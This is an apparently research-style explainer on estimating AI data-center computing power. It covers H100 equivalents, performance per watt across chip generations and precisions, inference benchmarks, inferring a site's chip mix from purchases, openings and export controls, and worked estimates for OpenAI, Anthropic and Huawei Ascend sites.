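A power figure can often show whether a chip count refers to GPUs or superchips. Fifty thousand GPUs need about 104 MW of IT power, while 50,000 superchips need about 209 MW. If a company announces 50,000 "GB200s" for a building with 110 MW of IT power, it must mean GPUs, unless it plans to install superchips elsewhere or run them far below their rated power. Without this check, an estimate can count each GPU as a superchip and also use the speed with sparsity. The data sheet lists that speed as 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a whole superchip, or 10.1 H100e, and multiplying it by the number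 of GPUs gives four times the true total.

In 2025 Nvidia called its Rubin rack "NVL144" because it counted the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately. It later went back to "NVL72" for the same 72 packages. Counting each package as one chip avoids the confusion.

There is also a smaller difference between the GPU in a GB200 rack and the B200 that Nvidia sells in eight-GPU servers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, against 10,000 for the GPU in a GB200. At 8 bits, the B200 therefore counts as about 2.27 H100e, compared with 2.53 for the GB200's GPU.

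### Why newer chips do more per watt

Part of the improvement comes from smaller transistors. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, and a smaller transistor has less capacitance. The A100 uses a 7-nanometer manufacturing process, the H100 and Blackwell use versions of a 5-nanometer process, and Rubin uses a 3-nanometer one. (These are marketing names and no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.)

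Lower precision saves chip area and power. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² small steps, so halving the number of digits cuts the multiplier circuit to about a quarter of its size. The circuits that add and move the numbers shrink only in proportion to n. Chip designers have mostly used the savings to fit twice as many operations into the same area and power, and sometimes more than twice.

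Larger matrix units improve performance per watt because moving a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, or n operations per number. A unit that handles larger blocks can therefore do more arithmetic with each number it fetches. Google's TPU v6e has 256 × 256 units, while the v5 chips had 128 × 128 units.

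Memory and packaging also affect the energy needed to move data. High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside the processor inside one package, so data travels millimeters instead of centimeters. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs also join two large pieces of silicon in a package, so data can pass between them without crossing the circuit board.

Part of the gain in performance per watt comes from the equipment around the chip. From the H100 to the GB200, performance per watt of IT power rose by a factor of 1.76. Performance per watt of TDP rose by a factor of 1.47, and the remaining factor of 1.19 came from a server and network that need less power for each watt of GPU. The chip's gain was modest partly because Nvidia made the GB200's Blackwell GPUs with nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100. From the A100 to the H100, when the process did change, the chip contributed a factor of 1.81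 and the equipment around it contributed 1.12.

Later chips usually have higher figures, but not always. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but a TDP 200 W higher, so its figure in the table is 6% lower. Nvidia used the extra power for 4-bit arithmetic, which is 50% faster than on the GB200, and for more memory, neither of which H100e measures. Similarly, the H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but the same H100e.

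### How the choice of precision changes the ranking

The next table shows each Nvidia chip's peak speed per IT watt at three precisions, in trillions of operations per second per watt.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| H100 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.36 (runs at 8-bit speed) |
| GB200 | 1.20 | 2.39 | 4.78 |
| GB300 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 6.77 |
| Rubin at maximum rack power | 1.11 | 4.87 | 9.74 |
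| Rubin at Nvidia's planning figure | 1.76 | 7.70 | 15.40 |

A Rubin rack at its maximum power rating does slightly less computation per watt than a GB200 rack at 16 bits, but twice as much at 8 bits. The GB300 does less per watt than the GB200 at 8 bits, but 41% more at 4 bits. Even the older A100 matches the H100 at 4 bits, because it has a 4-bit integer mode that Nvidia left out of the H100, though few developers have much use for that mode today.

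At 16 bits, Rubin is 12.8 times as fast as the A100 (4,000 divided by 312) and needs 3.9 times the IT power at its maximum rating, so it does 3.3 times as much per watt. At 8 bits, it is 28 times as fast and does 7.2 times as much per watt. The 4-bit ratios are the same as the 8-bit ones when based on the 35,000 trillion operations per second that Nvidia lists for training. For inference (running a finished model), Nvidia lists 50,000, which relies on hardware data compression and would raise the 4-bit per-watt ratio from 7.2 to 10.3. With Nvidia's lower planning figure for power, all of these per-watt ratios are 58% higher.

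With 100 MW of IT power, a data center could therefore run 28,000 to 44,000 Rubin GPUs, equal to 246,000 to 389,000 H100e, or 108,000 A100s, equal to 34,000 H100e. Using 16-bit speeds to calculate H100 equivalents would count each Rubin GPU as 4.0 H100s instead of 8.8, which would reduce the Rubin total by more than half.

Amazon's chips differ in the same way. Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 at 16 bits but almost twice as fast at 8. Some chips have no 8-bit mode. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* divides the 16-bit speed of such chips by the H100's 8-bit speed, which assumes their owners must do 8-bit work at 16 bits. That seems the right choice for estimating what a site can do, but it means that two sites with the same 16-bit speed can differ by a factor of two in H100e.

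The 8-bit basis suits large training runs, but Epoch AI notes that a 4-bit format is more likely for inference. Either precision works if the estimate uses it for every chip. The figures are not comparable if one comes from a press release that quotes 4-bit speed, as announcements of new chips now often do, and another comes from an H100 data sheet.

### Growth rates of 1.26, 1.34 and 1.6 a year

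The chips for a site that will open in a few years have no data sheet, so analysts extrapolate from a growth rate in performance per watt. Published growth rates differ because their sources calculate performance per watt using different figures for speed and power.

The rate of 1.34x a year comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which takes the ten leading systems at each date between 2019 and 2025 and divides their 16-bit peak speed by the power of the whole data center, including cooling. The 90% confidence interval is 1.25x to 1.43x. Nearly all of the improvement came from new chips, with visible jumps when the V100, A100 and H100 arrived. Better cooling and power delivery added less than 5% a year.

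This rate probably misses some progress, because the paper used a fixed ratio between chip power and IT power to estimate a system's power when its owner had not reported it. In the chip table, that ratio falls from 2.32 for the A100 to 1.74 for the GB200, or about 7% a year over the four years between them.

Chips alone have improved slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate of 40% a year for the leading GPUs and TPUs, also at 16 bits and counting only the chip's own power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same rate in 2026. The rates for leading chips and leading supercomputers can differ because the largest systems do not always use the most efficient chip. In 2024 the most efficient chip was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, against 1.4 trillion for the H100.

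Epoch AI uses the lowest rate, 1.26, in its dataset of GPU clusters to fill in figures for systems several years away, whose chips do not exist yet. This is a cautious assumption, and it fits recent chips well at 16 bits. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, 16-bit performance per watt of IT power grew by a factor of 1.22 to 1.32 a year, depending on which power figure for Rubin is right.

At 8 bits, the same pair of chips gives 1.39 to 1.50 a year. The rate reaches about 1.6 only when the comparison uses a lower precision for the newer chip. Going from the A100's 8-bit speed to Rubin's 4-bit training speed gives 1.56 to 1.68 a year, as does going from 16 bits on the A100 to 8 bits on Rubin. This higher rate may well describe how owners use the chips, since developers did move to lower precision as hardware allowed, but it is the wrong rate for projecting H100e, which stay at 8 bits.

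The efficiency of a company's fleet improves at a different rate from that of new systems, because old chips stay in service. Epoch AI's growth figures for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 imply that efficiency contributed a factor of about 1.33 a year. This is close to the 1.34 for supercomputers, but probably by coincidence, since the OpenAI figure describes an accumulating fleet at 8-bit precision and the supercomputer figure describes new systems at 16-bit precision.

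Over five years, the projected gain in efficiency differs about threefold between the lowest and highest rates. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 3.2 at 1.26 times a year, 4.3 at 1.34, 5.4 at 1.4 and 10.5 at 1.6. For a site that opens next year, the published specifications of the chips on order are a better guide than any of these rates, because efficiency improves in steps and the GB300 did not improve it at 8 bits.

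### What rated speed leaves out

The usual objection to H100e is that a chip can only do arithmetic on data that has reached it. Training large models gets around this fairly well, but not completely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed when it estimates the hardware needed for a training run. Inference can run much further below peak speed.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does about two operations with each one. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so for a single user it can do only about 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its rated 1,979 trillion.

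The remedy is to serve many requests at once, so that each parameter the chip reads does work for all of them. The number of simultaneous requests that would keep the arithmetic units fully busy is

B = f / (2m)

where f is the chip's speed in operations per second and m is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For the H100 this gives about 295 requests. The H200 has the same f but reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis, so it needs only about 206. With fewer requests than that, an H200 can be up to 43% faster than an H100, although both count as exactly 1 H100e.

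This formula overestimates the performance of real systems, because each request also has its own data. The model keeps a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, and the chip must read that cache for every new token. Different conversations can share little of it. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make the problem worse because their text can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs inference benchmarks, describes agentic inference as a whole-system problem. The caches strain the chips' memory and have to move to slower storage and back, and each new step of a conversation should go to the chips that already hold its cache.

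A test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius shows how much this can matter on identical chips. They ran 512 agent sessions for eight hours on one server with eight B300 GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that adding a shared storage tier for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the GPUs' input processing was spent on text they had already processed earlier in the session. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to pick a workload that needs it, but the server's computing power in H100e was the same in both runs.

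### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI responded to these limits with a second unit for comparing chips. Its Inference Performance Index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

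Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work. Its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Much of the difference comes from the links between chips. A GB300 in an NVL72 rack has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although both use the same generation of silicon. The rack lets 72 GPUs exchange data at full speed and pool their memory, compared with eight in the server.

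A GB300 needs 1.53 times the IT power of an H100, so the index's 25-fold gain in capacity per chip is about a 16-fold gain per watt. On 8-bit speed alone, the gain per watt is 1.66-fold. Nvidia's own measurements also show a large gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that GB300 racks process up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100's generation on recorded coding sessions with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

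Koparkar also says Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on that model. Based on rated 8-bit speeds, the gain would be 2.2 to 3.4 times. SemiAnalysis, whose workload Nvidia used, had not yet reviewed the result when Nvidia published it. Nvidia's "up to" figure comes from the point where the gap between the chips' curves is widest, so it would be wrong to multiply 15 by 30 and conclude that Rubin is 450 times as efficient as an H100.

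Those curves exist because throughput depends on how fast each user's answer has to be, so a single figure for tokens per megawatt means little without the speed that users were getting. According to Nexithon Technologies, results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 show a Vera Rubin system producing about 48,900 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced only about 800 in total, but 161 for each user. The slowest tenth of requests waited at least 9 seconds for a first token when the system was handling 1,536 requests, compared with 0.2 seconds when it was handling five.

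Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, sets targets for speed and waiting time, then counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting them. This is probably the best measure of what a customer gets from the electricity, but it requires access to the machine, and the result changes with the model and the software.

Rated speed, by contrast, stays the same for the life of the chip, and anyone can look it up for nearly every product, including chips that no outsider has tested. H100e per megawatt is therefore still the more practical figure for putting bounds on the hardware at a site or the training it could support, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten when used to estimate how many AI agents the site could run.

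The difference is already large worldwide. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives growth of 4.6-fold for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit speed in the year to mid-2026, which means the average unit of rated speed became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. A change in the chip mix alone can produce this increase, because each H100e of GB300s has about ten times the inference capacity of an H100. If those were the only two chips in the world, the GB300's share of total rated speed would only need to rise from 30% to about 62%.

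Not knowing which chips a site runs therefore adds far more uncertainty to an estimate of inference capacity than to one of rated speed. With 100 MW of IT power, the rated speed is about 69,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and 114,000 H100e if they are GB300s, a factor of about 1.7. Measured by the index, the two differ by a factor of 16.

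## Finding out which chips a site is likely to hold

An analyst can often rule out most types of chip at a site without seeing inside the building. The best evidence is a company's own statement of which chips it installed and how many. Without one, the analyst can check what the owner of the chips has bought, when each building began operating and, for some countries, what export controls allowed the owner to buy. If several types are still possible, the analyst can make a reasonable guess at their proportions from sales records.

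### Company statements

If a company states the type and number of its chips, those figures can replace the power estimate. Epoch AI uses company statements to count 200,000 Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site near Memphis. That is about 276,000 H100e, and the chips need about 353 MW of IT power if the Blackwells are GB200s. Blackwells make up 13% of these chips by number, 18% by power and 28% by speed. Someone who knew only the 353 MW and assumed all the chips were H100s would estimate 243,000 H100e, which is 12% too low.

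Many statements give the number of chips but not their type. For example, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that they are Blackwells, with a combined speed of about 280,000 H100 equivalents. The same number of Hoppers would provide 110,000 H100 equivalents.

Several statements can also describe the same chips. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s and later one of 100,000, and it is unclear whether the larger cluster includes the chips from the first two. Adding all three could count 48,000 chips twice. If the chips a company states would need far more power than the site has, the company is probably describing a plan or several sites together.

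### The owner's purchases

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a record of what a few companies bought covers most large sites. The record is most useful for ruling out chips that another company designs for its own use. For example, a Microsoft building that opened in 2025 almost certainly held no TPUs, because Google owned practically all of them. Ruling out TPUs this way is becoming less reliable, because Google and its supplier Broadcom have decided to sell them directly to Anthropic and to cloud companies. Epoch AI expects deliveries to begin in 2026.

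Knowing which chips a company has bought seldom narrows the list for a site to one type. At the end of 2025, Google owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s and Nvidia GPUs equivalent to 1.2 million, so a Google building could hold either or both.

The company that uses a site is a much worse guide to which chips it holds than the company that owns the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before its stock market listing. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software distributes work among Trainium chips, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Knowing that Anthropic is the tenant therefore rules out almost no type of chip. The chips at Colossus 1 stayed the same when Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026.

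The owner of the building may not own the chips. Forlini reports that partner companies provide the land, power and buildings for data centers Anthropic is setting up, so the landlord's earlier purchases might not help identify the chips there.

The purchase records have two limitations. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's AI computing capacity to "Other" owners, for whom it has no breakdown. Some of the records also come from studies of data centers. For example, Epoch AI worked out what SpaceX's AI company owned by analyzing its sites, so using that record to identify the chips at the same sites would be circular. Epoch AI therefore uses only the ownership data that is independent of these studies.

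### When each building began operating

Satellite images show roughly when workers finish a building and install its cooling equipment. Epoch AI then looks at which chips the owner acquired one quarter before that date. It assumes, for example, that a Google data center that began operating in the first quarter of 2026 holds a mix of TPU v6e and v7 chips, and that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s.

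Nvidia's sales changed quickly enough for the date to matter. These approximate shares come from Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's financial reports.

| Period of sale | Nvidia's mix by revenue |
|---|---|
| Most of 2022 | Mainly A100 |
| 2023 and 2024 | About 80% H100 and H200; much of the rest was chips for China |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | About 33% Blackwell |
| February to April 2025 | Nearly 70% Blackwell |
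| August to October 2025 | Mostly Blackwell, two-thirds of it B300 |

Each chip type's share of revenue is close to its share of power, at least for recent chips. Epoch AI's price estimates for 2025 average about $25,600 for a Hopper and $37,000 for a GB200-type GPU, which is just under $18 per watt of IT power for both. If Blackwells bring in 70% of revenue and Hoppers the other 30%, Blackwells make up about 62% of the chips but 70% of the power.

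This suggests that it would be overconfident to assume the building in the Microsoft example holds only one type of GPU. With 100 MW of IT power, a building that matched Nvidia's 70/30 sales mix would have about 105,000 H100e, compared with 121,000 if it held only GB200-type GPUs.

A site's opening date rules out newer chips more reliably than older ones. A hall that was full in mid-2024 cannot have opened with Blackwells, which Nvidia first shipped late that year. But Nvidia was still selling Hoppers in late 2025, and an owner can put older or second-hand chips in a new building.

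The date must also be for the right part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. The first group were GB200s and the second were GB300s, so a single opening date for the campus would give the wrong type for half the chips.

### How long chips wait before they run

The one-quarter lag is an assumption with little direct evidence. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, but the customer may be a company that assembles servers. The chips may then spend more time in transit or storage before technicians install them. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

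Technical problems can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. A building finished that spring may have been partly empty or filled with Hoppers, though someone relying on sales records would expect Blackwells.

An average lag can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of two-thirds of all chips spending a year in storage while the rest go into service almost immediately. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, the stock a year ago would be 40% of today's. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would therefore imply that 40% of today's stock is running.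 In Epoch AI's example, 60% would be running, and those chips would be newer on average than the uniform lag implies.

The lag has a larger effect on estimates that start from purchases. Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was running. An estimate that starts from the power in use leaves out chips that aren't running yet, so the lag affects only the mix of chips.

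### What export controls allowed

US export controls limit the chips available to buyers in China. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that complied with the rules, from late 2022 until the US banned them in October 2023. It sold the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, from February 2024 until April 2025, and received permission in late 2025 to sell the H200. A Chinese data center that opened in late 2024 is therefore more likely to hold H20s than H100s.

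Epoch AI cites a Bernstein report that rates the H20 at 2,368 on a scale that multiplies speed by the number of bits per operation. That corresponds to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. Mistaking H20s for H100s would therefore overstate each chip's speed almost sevenfold.

A site is more likely to hold Chinese chips after each ban, but production limits how many sites they can fill. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. Epoch AI estimates each at roughly 0.26 H100e, so the 2025 sales total only about 29,000 H100e. Huawei's output, covered in the next section, is much larger.

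Export controls rule out only new legal sales. A Chinese company could have bought H800s before the 2023 ban and installed them a year later, and smuggled chips would not appear in the official record. The controls are therefore good evidence of what a typical Chinese owner has, but weak evidence that a particular building contains no banned chips.

### Dividing the power among the remaining types

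If several types are still possible, the simplest assumption is that the site or company received them in the same proportions as other buyers. The power must then be split by each type's share of the total power, not by its share of the units. If the seller shipped nᵢ chips of type i and each needs wᵢ watts of IT power, the power share of that type is

sᵢ = nᵢwᵢ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …)

Epoch AI uses round numbers to show how to estimate a company's chip mix from overall sales. Suppose Nvidia sold 1 million H100s at 1,500 W each and 1 million A100s at 1,000 W each. The H100s need 1,500 MW and the A100s need 1,000 MW, a 60/40 split by power. If OpenAI added 100 MW of these chips, it probably added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

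Dividing each chip's share of the power by its watts gives 40,000 of each chip, which matches the equal numbers sold. With the A100 at 0.315 H100e, their combined speed is about 52,600 H100e. Splitting the power 50/50 because Nvidia sold equal numbers would give 33,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s, or three A100s for every two H100s. Their combined speed would be 49,000 H100e, about 7% too low.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

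Epoch AI used this method to estimate OpenAI's computing speed at the end of 2025. OpenAI's reported capacity rose by 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips in each addition matched what Nvidia was selling outside China at the time, allowing for the deployment lag. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips and reportedly rents them on multi-year contracts, so chips from earlier additions should still be in its fleet.

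Leaving out the few remaining A100s, Hoppers make up 60% of the chips in the resulting fleet, or about 1.48 for each Blackwell. They account for 51% of the fleet's power and 37% of its speed. Hoppers and Blackwells together average about 945 H100e per megawatt.

After small corrections to the reported 1,900 MW, the median estimate of IT power is 1,950 MW. Multiplying this by 945 H100e per MW gives 1.84 million H100e. The full model gives a median of 1.74 million, partly because it includes the A100s and the slightly less efficient GB300s. Its 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

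The next table shows roughly how much each uncertain input contributes to that interval. Each row sets one input to either end of its 90% range in Epoch AI's model and keeps the others at their medians.

| Uncertain input | Range | OpenAI's speed (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment lag | 0.5 to 2 quarters | 1.44–2.02 |
| Whether 1.9 GW means IT power | multiplier of 0.73 to 1.05 | 1.28–1.85 |
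| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | multiplier of 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.51–2.01 |
| IT equipment outside the servers | multiplier of 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.47–1.98 |
| Rounding to 0.1 GW | ±34 MW | 1.71–1.77 |

The lag matters because OpenAI added two-thirds of its power in 2025, just as Nvidia was switching from Hopper to Blackwell. With a lag of half a quarter, the 2025 additions match Nvidia's sales from mid-November 2024 to mid-November 2025, when Blackwells dominated. With a lag of two quarters, they match sales from July 2024 to June 2025, which included many more Hoppers. The choice of lag would hardly change the answer in a year when Nvidia sold only one generation.

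Uncertainty about whether the 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power mostly affects the lower end of the interval. In the one case in ten where it is facility power, the model divides the estimate by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. A PUE of 1.37, near the middle of that range, reduces the estimate from 1.74 million to about 1.27 million. The lowest 5% of the model's results come largely from these cases, so the interval extends further below the median than above it.

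Uncertainty about Nvidia's sales mix has little effect on the estimated computing power per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The average is about 960 H100e per megawatt using Huang's figures and about 930 using the model's, a difference of 3%.

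A more serious concern is that OpenAI may not be a typical Nvidia customer. If its suppliers received Blackwells earlier than most buyers, the estimate of 1.74 million is too low. The estimate also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them could raise it by up to about 25%.

Epoch AI checked the estimate from power against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It used the two totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divided that rate by the hourly price of an H100e. This gave the 1.64 million H100e already mentioned, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

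The spending estimate is good evidence of total computing power because it does not depend on megawatts or watts per chip, but it is poor evidence of the mix of chips. A 2025 SemiAnalysis survey put rental prices at $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is about $1.30 per H100-equivalent for both. The same bill could therefore pay for a fleet of Hoppers or a smaller fleet of Blackwells with the same total computing power.

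### Anthropic's mixed fleet

The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Nvidia's sales mix is not enough to estimate which chips Anthropic uses, because Anthropic also uses TPUs and Trainium chips.

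Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs have similar average efficiency, so Epoch AI combines them at 977 H100e per megawatt. It puts Trainium2 at 754. The remaining question is how much of the power went to Trainium2. Amazon's Indiana campus, which it built for Anthropic, had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025, and this suggests a share of about half. Epoch AI uses a median of 52% and a range of 35% to 70%. The average is then

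0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per MW

Multiplying by the model's median of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

The estimate is not very sensitive to the Trainium2 share. When Epoch AI raised the share from 20% to 80%, the median fell by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Trainium2 is 23% less efficient than the other chips on average, so moving all of their power to Trainium2 would lower the total by 23%. Moving 60% of the power has 60% of that effect, or about 14 percentage points. By comparison, the estimate almost doubles from the low end to the high end of the range for total power.

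The mix matters more when the chips differ more in performance per watt. If Anthropic's other chips had all been GB200s, at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the same change in the Trainium2 share would have lowered the total by 24%. For a mix of A100s and GB200s, whose efficiencies differ by a factor of 3.6, the share of each chip would be the main uncertainty.

The number of chips also depends much more on the mix of chips than their speed does. A Trainium2 needs about 871 W of IT power, while the average chip in OpenAI's Nvidia mix needs about 1,710 W. If Anthropic's other chips were like OpenAI's, raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% would increase the number of chips by 48%, from about 960,000 to 1.43 million.

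Later evidence supports a Trainium2 share of about half or somewhat more. A 52% share of Anthropic's power implies about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over one million. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, equal to roughly 300,000 Trainium2 chips, which would account for the increase. Even if Anthropic already had a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, those chips would have used about 63% of its power, which is still within the assumed range.

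Anthropic's spending fits the power estimate less well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, although its estimated power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, and because TPUs and Trainium chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. But the memo's 1.4 GW figure could also be too high, and that error would change the estimate of computing power far more than any plausible error in the chip mix.

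The 2025 mix is out of date for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the added chips are older. Colossus 1, which has mostly Hopper GPUs, provides only about 780 H100e per megawatt, close to the figure for Trainium2.

### Retired and replaced chips

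Cumulative sales include chips that a company has bought but no longer runs. Owners remove old chips first, so the working fleet is usually newer than cumulative sales suggest, but older than the mix of chips now being sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, yet Hoppers made up most of the chips in OpenAI's estimated fleet.

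Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but does not subtract retired or failed chips from its sales totals. There is little hard data on how long chips last. The blogger Sean Goedecke collected several claims suggesting that they last a long time. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has said it still runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load. Both companies profit from the belief that their chips last, but A100s are still easy to rent, which supports the claim.

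A company's financial accounts are a poor guide to when it will retire its chips, because depreciation schedules determine only when the cost appears in the accounts. A fully depreciated chip can keep running, and an owner can remove one early if a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity. The schedules are also disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, while the research firm Alpine Macro considered such fears overstated.

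Retiring old chips has little effect on the world's total computing speed because sales have grown so fast. If the computing speed sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old account for only about 6% of all the speed ever sold. Their share of electrical power is larger because they are less efficient, at about 15% if efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year.

At a single site the effect can be much larger. An owner who replaced A100s with GB200s would multiply the site's computing speed by about 3.6 without using more power, and an analyst who relied on the site's opening date would miss the change. Owners have the most reason to replace chips when they cannot get more electricity, because the old chips use power that new ones could use.

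The estimate for OpenAI would change less. If its suppliers had replaced all the chips in the 0.2 GW it had in 2023 with GB200s, its total of 1.74 million H100e would rise by about 100,000 (6%) assuming the old chips were H100s, or 170,000 (10%) assuming they were A100s.

Replacing a site's chips may leave signs visible from outside. GB200 racks need liquid cooling, so installing them in an older hall may mean adding or changing cooling equipment, and satellite images taken before and after could show the work. Swapping one air-cooled server for another would be much harder to detect.

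## Estimating a site that runs Huawei chips

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, provides about 490 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Nvidia's H100, which came out three years earlier, provides about 690. An analyst who assumes that a Huawei site holds Nvidia chips will therefore overstate its speed, by about 40% if the assumed chips are H100s and by a factor of 2.5 if they are GB200s.

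The Ascend figures are also less certain than Nvidia's. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI notes that it could not find the TDP of some Chinese chips, so the power draw of an installed Ascend usually has to be estimated from figures for whole systems or sites.

### The Ascend 910B, 910C and 950

Speeds in this table are in trillions of operations per second without sparsity. The sign ≈ marks values that depend on a calculation or a rough comparison, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

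| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | H100e per chip | Chip or card power (W) | IT watts per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | ≈330 | ≈330–660 | ≈0.17–0.33 | – | – | – |
| Ascend 910C | ≈750–780 | ≈1,500 | 0.76 | ≈785–890 | ≈1,370–1,660 | ≈460–560 |
| Ascend 950PR, as sold in the Atlas 350 card | ≈390 | ≈780 | ≈0.39 | 600 | ≈1,040 | ≈380 |
| Ascend 950DT | ≈500 | 1,000 | 0.51 | ≈1,030 | ≈1,790 | ≈270–280 |

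Sources agree closely on the speed of the 910C. Cottier and Bye put it at 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures. SemiAnalysis gives 300 petaFLOP/s (300,000 trillion operations per second) at 16 bits for a system of 384 chips. That is 781 trillion per chip, or 0.79 H100e if the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits.

The sources agree less well on the 910C's power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry for another site in Inner Mongolia, lists 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, which works out to about 1,370 W per 910C. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1,550 W. Huawei's 384-chip system needs about 1,460 W per chip, and adding 14% for other IT equipment would raise that to 1,660 W. The chip power in the table is the IT power at the two sites divided by 1.74, the factor Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies to chips from makers other than Nvidia.

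According to Epoch AI's comparison, the 910B is about a third as fast as an H100. The Horinger totals fit a lower value of about 0.17 H100 equivalents per chip, which would be correct if the 910B did 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed.

The 950 comes in two versions with the same computing silicon. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory and suits generating an answer. Epoch AI puts the 950DT at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is half the speed of an H100 and two-thirds that of a 910C.

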